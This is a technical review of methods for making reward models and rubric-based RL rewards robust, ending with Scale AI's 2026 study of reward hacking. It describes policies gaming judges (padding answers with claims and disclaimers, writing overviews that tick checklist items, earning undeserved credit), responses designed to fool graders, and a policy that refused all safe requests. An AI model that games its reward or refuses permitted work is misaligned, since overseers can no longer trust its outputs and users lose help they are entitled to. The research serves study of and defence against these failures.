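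### Crome on reward-model benchmarks

The paper mainly compares Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs with answers borrowed from other questions but does not edit particular attributes. With Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary reward model scored 81.2 on RewardBench, RRM 82.5 and Crome 87.8. Crome's gains over RRM were largest in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points).

These headline figures come from reward models that read two answers together and choose the better one. With Bradley-Terry reward models, the usual kind for PPO and GRPO, Crome's lead over RRM was smaller (85.5 to 83.5), and Crome did worse on difficult chat comparisons (65.8 to 69.2). On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, Crome scored higher overall (63.6 to 62.0) but lower in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

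The evidence on length is stronger. On 761 selected RewardBench comparisons in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, the ordinary reward model chose correctly 63.5% of the time, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Crome evidently learned something about length that carried over to relevant answers.

Crome uses reWordBench to test features not singled out during training. The benchmark alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos or irrelevant text. The original data was not public, so the test used a version rebuilt from the benchmark's description. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations, by 9.1 points on average.

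The average gain depends heavily on three tests that added jailbreak instructions, which try to get around a model's safety rules. Gains on those tests were between 28 and 51 points, and without them the average is about 4 points. In another test, the researchers added the losing program to the end of the winning one, where it would never run, and vice versa. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM on this test because training on edited attributes had left it much more sensitive to the irrelevant code.

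### Edits, ties and the choice of attributes

The team repeated the experiment with different kinds of ties. The table gives accuracy in points above or below RRM:

| Training pairs added | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edited pairs and ties on unrelated questions | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Edited pairs and ties between paraphrases | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
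| Edited pairs and ties between answers with matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Edited pairs and both unrelated and matched ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

For matched content, the oracle rewrote the worse answer to match the substance of the better one while keeping its style closer to the original. Srivastava and colleagues state that every kind of tie outperforms edited pairs alone, but in their own results two kinds scored slightly lower on RewardBench, and the ties on unrelated questions, which Crome uses by default, scored lower on reWordBench. Most of the improvement over RRM came from the edited pairs, and the default ties mainly reversed the decline those pairs caused on difficult chat comparisons.

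Crome also performed markedly worse on RewardBench when answers were edited for emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice instead of the oracle's attributes. Using a weaker oracle, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reduced Crome's score to 85.2, still above RRM's.

Crome does more than copy the judgments of its oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The oracle scored 85.0 on RewardBench when asked to choose between answers directly, while the Crome model trained on its edits scored 87.9. More data does not explain Crome's lead over RRM either. RRM's score stayed at about 82.6 when it was given 50% more training examples, while Crome still reached about 86 when its own training set was cut by a third.

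The oracle nevertheless determines what counts as quality. Any attribute it omits is treated as spurious, even an important one. It can also count as quality a feature that another method would remove. In one of the paper's examples, conciseness is a quality to improve, so the edited pair trains the reward model to prefer brevity.

The 2025 preprint of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes a theorem in which the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. This would be valuable because there are so many possible exploits. But the theorem assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a real quality never changes a spurious one. In the paper's own example, making an answer more accurate means adding explanations, which also makes it longer. A reward model trained on the original and edited answers can learn to value either the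 accuracy or the length. The final version of the paper leaves formal guarantees to future research.

### Policies trained with Crome

The team tested Crome under optimisation in two ways, neither of which used PPO or GRPO. In best-of-n sampling, Crome selected answers from a fixed Gemma model. With 32 candidates per prompt, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%.

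Selecting from more candidates still made answers less safe, though the decline was smaller with Crome. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful WildGuardTest prompts that obtain a harmful answer, rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

In each of the DPO experiment's three rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a training pair. Crome's policy had a length-corrected win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. Before the correction, Crome's win rate was 78.5%, so 18.6 points depended on length. Its answers were only about 4% shorter than those of the ordinary policy. Crome produced better answers at a given length, but they were still long, which raised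 its uncorrected win rate.

### Looking for the remaining biases

Controlled rewriting can also help researchers find biases that a correction missed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines biases in preference models, including those toward jargon and vague answers. For vagueness, it prompts a language model to make an answer sound comprehensive by mentioning many aspects without explaining any of them. A second prompt then produces a more specific version of roughly the same length that goes deeper into the most relevant aspect.

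If the two versions differed in length, a preference for the vague one could be another preference for long answers. Comparing two rewritten versions also reduces the risk of measuring the language model's style, because the model rewrote both. ODIN's length loss would have no effect on a difference in specificity. Crome could address it if the oracle listed specificity as an attribute, but if the oracle listed only broad coverage, the reward model could learn to prefer the vague answer.

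## Rubrics as Rewards: a checklist for every prompt

Crome's oracle identifies the qualities that matter for each question, but the reward model trained on its edits still returns a score without reasons. With rubric rewards, a judge applies written criteria to every answer the policy generates throughout training.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect using rubrics to reduce the influence of length, formatting and annotators' biases on the reward. If a criterion requires an answer to state a particular dose, the answer gets no credit for length itself. Developers can also rewrite a bad criterion without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

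### From general principles to specific rules

An early version of the idea used one short list of principles for all prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used about ten principles, and no human labels for harm, to train an assistant to be harmless. A model first used the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then learned from the rewritten answers. Next, a language model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the team trained a preference model on these comparisons and on human judgments of helpfulness.

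One aim of Constitutional AI was to remove the evasiveness that human feedback had caused. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful requests, and it often refused to answer questions that were merely controversial. Constitutional AI set out the standard as explicit principles, but these influenced the policy only through a preference model, so reinforcement learning still maximised a single learned score.

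In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) put the rules directly into the reward. They considered a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" too vague for a deployed chatbot, so they divided the desired behaviour into yes-or-no propositions. For a request that the policy should refuse, these include whether the answer contains a short apology, says it can't comply, or uses judgmental language.

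A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true of an answer. The total reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where r is an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness. Some of the φᵢ combine several propositions, for example into the probability that the answer is an ideal refusal.

To set the weights wᵢ, the team generated four answers to each prompt and ranked them according to the rules. For a request to refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair in which answer a ranks above answer b, the loss is

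max(0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a))

It reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose r gives a polite refusal 1.5 and a judgmental one 2.0, and the estimated probabilities of judgmental language are 0.05 and 0.95. A weight of −2 on that proposition changes the totals to 1.4 and 0.1, so the polite refusal leads by 1.3, which is enough. But if the policy later produces a judgmental refusal that r scores at 4.0, with the same estimated probability of 0.95, its total is 2.1 and it ranks above the polite one. The rules can correct the ranking only if their weights are large enough to offset r's errors.

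The team compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. Human evaluators, who did not know which policy had written which answer, checked the first two columns. In the last, an independent classifier called Llama Guard 2 checked answers to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

| Training | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | No forbidden content, WildChat |
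|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Human labels produced the safest policy, but it refused 15% of the safe requests. Rule-based rewards reduced this to 3% but made the policy somewhat less safe. They also required researchers to label only 518 answers, which were used to tune the grading model's prompts.

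In an earlier attempt with human labels, the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation and earned a perfect safety score. The comparison data contained too few bad refusals, so the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The team added more before running the comparison in the table. Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy writes one. This depends on a capable grader. The largest one they tested judged 94% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 44%.

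### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rules for refusals can cover many prompts, but a good medical answer must contain different facts for every question. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, therefore gave each prompt its own rubric. Their method, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), prompts a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria based on the question and a reference answer. Each criterion is a single sentence that a judge can apply without outside knowledge. The model labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

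GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, wrote them for a similar number of science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

With explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria the rubric has.

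One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. One calculates the total correctly and recommends giving all 780 mEq, while the other is only "about 150 mEq over four hours".

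| Criterion | Weight | "Give 780 mEq" | "Give about 150 mEq" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly (important) | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
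| Reward | | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 |

The answer with the dangerous dose gets twice the reward. The full rubric would not reverse this, because neither answer explains why the first dose should be small or warns about overcorrection. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response missing an essential item is invalid, but the weighted sum does not enforce this, so an answer can make up for the missing item by meeting other criteria.

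In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric with its labels and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1. A good judge could treat the wrong dose as decisive. But developers can no longer see how much each criterion counted, and the reward again depends on an overall impression, although a better-informed one. *MatrixReward* (2026) instead uses "implicit" for a judge that gives a separate verdict on every criterion in a single call.

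### Results in medicine and science

The medical experiments used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each conversation has its own rubric, which a judge applies. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that those written for a specific query distinguished good answers from bad ones most accurately.

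Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B policies using GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

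A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, which made it possible to compare generated rubrics with those written by physicians:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
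| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Letting the judge see a reference answer, without a rubric, produced much of the improvement over a plain rating. Turning that answer into criteria added another four points. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, which the paper calls a significant improvement. Two apparently identical training setups in the same paper scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so a 0.3-point difference is weak evidence that the rubric method is better.

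Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls did not help because a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Their wording may be another reason. Gunjal and colleagues say that they phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns credit, but the pitfall in their bicarbonate example reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. A judge that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

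Rubrics were especially useful with a weak judge. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model graded the training answers, the resulting policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The gain was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

These experiments provide good evidence that rubrics can improve training, but little evidence about reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that learned to fool it could have scored well on both. In the main experiment, the evaluation was somewhat more independent of training because it used physicians' criteria, while the policies had trained on generated rubrics. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because a policy has to choose the correct option, but it does not measure the quality of a long medical answer.

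### Checklists built from possible failures

Developers can also write a checklist by asking how an answer might fail, instead of starting from a good answer. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for 130,000 instructions from WildChat in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Four models of different sizes answered each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways a response could fail, phrased them as yes-or-no questions, and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100.

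A judge scores the response on each question from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 scores to reduce noise. If a program can check a requirement exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, the method averages the program's result with the judge's score. The final score is the average over the questions, weighted by importance.

Averaging the two checks helps when they make different mistakes, but it can score a bad response too high. In one example, the user asked for a Spanish translation and the response was gibberish in several languages. A program accepted it as Spanish and the judge gave it 0, so the average for that question was 50. The weighted sum also conflicts with the paper's definition of a checklist, which says a response is acceptable only if it satisfies every item.

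The team used these scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The policy wrote two responses to each instruction, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred response. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. For comparison, it also let ArmoRM, a leading single-score reward model called Skywork, and the same judge without a checklist choose the preferred responses:

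| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test instruction following, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general assistance. On IFEval, another test of instruction following, training with checklists raised the score from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it. Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved all five benchmarks, but Skywork did better on both tests of general assistance, so the paper's title is too strong. Training on the judge's preferences without a checklist lowered every score, so the benefit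 did not come simply from having a larger model choose the responses.

How the team wrote the checklists also mattered. Checklists extracted directly from the instruction, without considering possible failures, produced a FollowBench score of 72.8 instead of 75.3. On RewardBench, checklist scores were much less accurate than ArmoRM on safety (71.4 vs. 90.5) and reasoning (88.5 vs. 97.3). This is another case where a less accurate ranker trained a better policy on some tasks.

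In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues also saw the policy sometimes write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response, which they suspected was reward hacking. An overview of a report can mention every topic on a checklist without containing the report. The team added a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist that the response directly address the request, leave out unnecessary information and suit the context. This is a sensible fix for an exploit that someone has already noticed, but because the requirement's weight is finite, a policy can still partly compensate for failing it by meeting other requirements.

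### RubricHub and larger rubrics

Short rubrics can stop being informative as policies improve, because many answers meet every criterion. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a collection of about 110,000 questions and generated rubrics in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Several frontier models first propose criteria after seeing a reference response, and another step merges duplicates and resolves conflicts. A model then compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles a specific edge case.

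Even a strong model like Qwen3-235B earned only about 60% of the available points on average. Medical and writing questions have more than 30 criteria each, and the training reward is again a weighted average of met-or-not-met verdicts. If 30 criteria had equal weights, an answer that failed the most important one would lose only 3% of the reward. A more detailed rubric therefore needs more carefully chosen weights.

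A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with RaR's rubrics and 62.1 when trained with new rubrics for the same medical questions. It reached 69.3 when it was first fine-tuned on high-scoring answers and then trained on RubricHub's own questions. This is above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, and Li and colleagues present it as a state-of-the-art result.

The result is impressive for such a small model, but training on one set of detailed rubrics may partly teach a policy how to satisfy another. The policy also beat GPT-5 83.2 to 80.0 on LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark, which is some evidence of a broader improvement. The version trained for science scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, against GPT-5's 85.7.

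### Rubrics in developers' own training

DeepSeek's publications describe a move towards judges that state their criteria. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. With six votes, the model's RewardBench average rose from 87.0 to 89.6. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes criteria and weights for each query before giving an overall score from 1 to 10.

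This resembles implicit aggregation, except that the judge writes a rubric after seeing the responses. The rubric can then cover qualities that one written in advance would miss, but a persuasive response might also influence the choice of criteria, which can't happen when the rubric is fixed beforehand.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes how to train a deep research model, which searches for information and writes long answers with citations, using rubrics that change during training. The judge scores each final answer against weighted criteria specific to the question. The paper argues that concrete criteria make the judge less biased and its scores more consistent between runs. Consistent scores are useful for comparing answers, but they can still be wrong. In the SRaR experiments, for example, the judge made most of its errors consistently.

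### Checking criteria with programs

A program can check some criteria without a judge. If a question asks what time a clock in a photograph shows, a program can compare the time in the response with the correct time, even if judging the explanation requires a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division between program-checked and model-judged criteria to train models that answer questions about images.

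When a program can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and the program compares it with the target. The extractor does not see the target, because it might copy that value instead of the one in the response. For other criteria, a judge model gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Neither model sees the image, because a model that did might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

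The method, RLR³, also limits how far a response can make up for failures on some criteria with points from others. A response receives no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. In the bicarbonate example, the dangerous answer would no longer win, but the short answer would also get zero because it leaves out the formula. The choice of essential criteria therefore matters much more.

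RLR³ also rescales each criterion within a group of responses before applying this rule. If every response scores above a threshold, the worst gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. This makes small differences easier to learn from, but it can be harsh on good responses. When a whole group does well on two essential criteria, the rule treats any response that scores below the best on both as only partly satisfying them and gives it no reward.

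Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with training that rewarded only answers a program could check, using three sets of training questions and a Qwen3 vision-language model with 30 billion parameters. RLR³ produced higher average scores on 15 benchmarks with all three sets (77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4 and 78.2 versus 77.4). Before either kind of training, the model scored 73.5. The researchers chose the best checkpoint from each run using the same benchmarks, so the trained models' scores are somewhat inflated.

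Their most useful evidence on reward hacking comes from an audit of the model that extracts values and judges criteria. The researchers constructed 1,000 bad responses, including ones that never gave a final answer and ones designed to fool the grader. The last four columns give the rate at which the grader wrongly awarded credit:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Designed to fool the grader |
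|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| With targets visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

Program checks reduced undeserved credit in all four categories, but accuracy on ordinary responses was slightly higher without them, so a test of ordinary accuracy alone would have shown no reason to use them. On the responses designed to fool the grader, however, criteria with program checks had a higher error rate (21.4%) than those left to the judge (13.7%). The comparison program may be exact, but it depends on a language model to extract the right value.

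Of these rubric and checklist experiments, this audit tests most directly for exploitable errors. Viswanathan and colleagues reported a suspected exploit and changed their checklists in response, while the main evidence for RaR and RubricHub is benchmark scores. However, the audit used prepared responses, and a policy in training can discover others that nobody thought to include. Scale AI's 2026 study instead examined how trained policies exploit their rubrics.

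## Scale AI's 2026 study: how trained models exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers, either by writing answers that the judge wrongly credits or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A more accurate judge helps only with the first problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

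### Two training judges and a reference panel

The Scale AI team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, as in RaR. In each field, the team trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is much cheaper to run, and Gunjal and colleagues had used it for RaR.

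A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of the weak judge's errors gave undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly denied it on 4.4%.

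The panel can be wrong too, so the team compared each judge with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and failures equal weight. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. When it disagrees with the panel, it is therefore less clear which is right.

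### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each policy every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt.

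The table applies the formula to a single answer to the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate, with invented weights and verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges rejecting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
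| Explains why the first dose is small | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Warns about overcorrection | 2 | Not met | Met | 2 of 3 |

The first criterion doesn't count because the policy already had credit for it. The other three criteria have a total weight of 10. Only the recommended dose, with a weight of 5, is rejected by all three judges on the panel, so the exploitation rate is 50%. If a majority were enough, it would be 70%. Because they require a unanimous panel, Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, which is right unless all three judges make the same mistake.

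Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The team repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

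The rate can rise even when a policy isn't collecting more undeserved credit. Suppose a policy gains 39 wrong credits and 61 deserved ones between two checkpoints, a rate of 39%. If it then runs out of easy improvements and gains another 39 wrong credits but only 21 deserved ones, the rate rises to 65%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a remedy that randomly omits criteria, avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

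The rewards are better evidence of hacking. In medicine, the weak judge's score rose throughout training, but the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

The decline also appeared on HealthBench, which was scored by a different grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain to reward hacking. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%.

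The team trained only one policy in each setting, so it could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that several central results in the literature share this weakness. The increase under the weak judge is fairly secure because it appeared in both fields and at three model sizes, but the evidence for the strong judge comes from only two runs.

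Even the strong judge's low exploitation rate could leave out answers that fool both the judge and the panel. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a much weaker policy, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to exploit stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B.

### Three recurring errors

To find out why the training judges gave undeserved credit, the team collected 53,447 cases that the whole panel had rejected. They used GPT-5.4 to describe what had gone wrong in each case, based on the judges' explanations, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions into three groups.

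One criterion in the rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented, but each would earn credit from a judge that made the error in question:

| Error | Share of cases | Answer | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | It leaves out the dilution. |
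| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin concentration normally falls during pregnancy." | The judge has to supply the cause. |
| Accepting a related claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume increases during pregnancy." | It does not compare plasma with red cells. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both judges' errors fell into the three categories in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect fundamental limits of grading with rubrics, not the blind spots of a particular model. A simpler explanation may be that both judges used the same rubrics, and any rubric with many compound criteria gives a judge many chances to credit a criterion that is only partly met. The three categories are also broad enough to cover almost any verdict that is too generous.

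Clearer instructions may not prevent the first error, because the grading prompt already told the judges to mark a criterion as unmet if the answer failed any part of it. Splitting a compound criterion in two would make each part harder to overlook, but a judge could still infer a missing claim or accept a vaguer one.

### When the rubric is incomplete

The second failure appeared even with the strong judge. The team compared the final policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 medical prompts. The panel of three models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when grading without them.

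The judges that worked without the rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

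Each of the three judges gave the trained policy higher marks for completeness and lower marks overall. Their instructions influenced this result, because the prompt said that a response listing many items and getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the starting model, whose answers averaged about 2,100 characters, compared with 5,800 for the trained policy.

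The factual correctness score also depends on length. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3, however many claims it makes. If 10% of claims contain a minor error, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three and gets a 3, even though its claims are just as reliable.

This may explain much of the decline in factual correctness. When the team followed answers to the same prompts through training, meeting more of the criteria that ask for content correlated with making more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). A patient reading the longer answer would still see more false statements.

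Response quality declined less when models were trained with a stronger judge. In medicine, the overall rating without rubrics fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

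### Rewarding content without penalising errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the second failure to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the total weight. Most of these required facts, while others required disclaimers or a particular style. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or forbid something, accounted for 8.6%.

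The imbalance is understandable because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add. A policy can then raise its score by covering extra topics, and it loses little if some of what it adds is wrong.

The policy trained with the strong judge improved mainly on what the rubrics rewarded most. Its score on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Such disclaimers are especially easy to add because advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical question.

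This evidence is correlational. The team did not change the balance of the rubrics and retrain, so other features of the reward may have contributed. The weighted sum is an obvious candidate because it lets easy criteria offset critical ones, the problem that ProRubric addresses.

The two ways of grading disagreed much less on the same policy's answers to HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its weight to absence-based criteria. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts when grading with the rubrics and the starting model on 57% when grading without them. The overall rating without rubrics fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why its answers lost less quality. A likelier reason is that its answers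 grew to only 1.7 times their original length.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing kind of experiment, although on a much narrower task. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's requests according to ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use. A 4-billion-parameter policy has to explain each of the program's decisions by naming the features that determined it. The researchers can run the program on every possible combination of features, so they know exactly which explanations are right.

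Their exact reward is based on the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the relevant features that the policy names) and precision (the share of the named features that are relevant). If three features determine a decision and the policy names eight, including those three, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8. The F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.375 / (1 + 0.375) = 0.55

A reward that measures only recall gives this padded explanation full marks, much as a rubric without absence-based criteria would.

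The researchers trained policies from the same starting model with different rewards. With the exact reward, the true score on new programs rose from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. With the recall-only reward, the policy named more features and its true score ended at 0.69, while the reward reached 0.97. Another reward that ignored irrelevant features produced the same exploit, and the true score fell to 0.67. Because the researchers changed only the reward, the missing penalty for irrelevant features caused the padding. A length limit would not have helped much with the second flawed reward, since the policy named extra features without writing unusually long explanations.

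### The self-internalization gap

Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a cheaper way to decide when to stop training, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how close the policy's ordinary answers have come to those it writes when it can see the rubric.

For each of 300 test prompts, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

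gap = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it]

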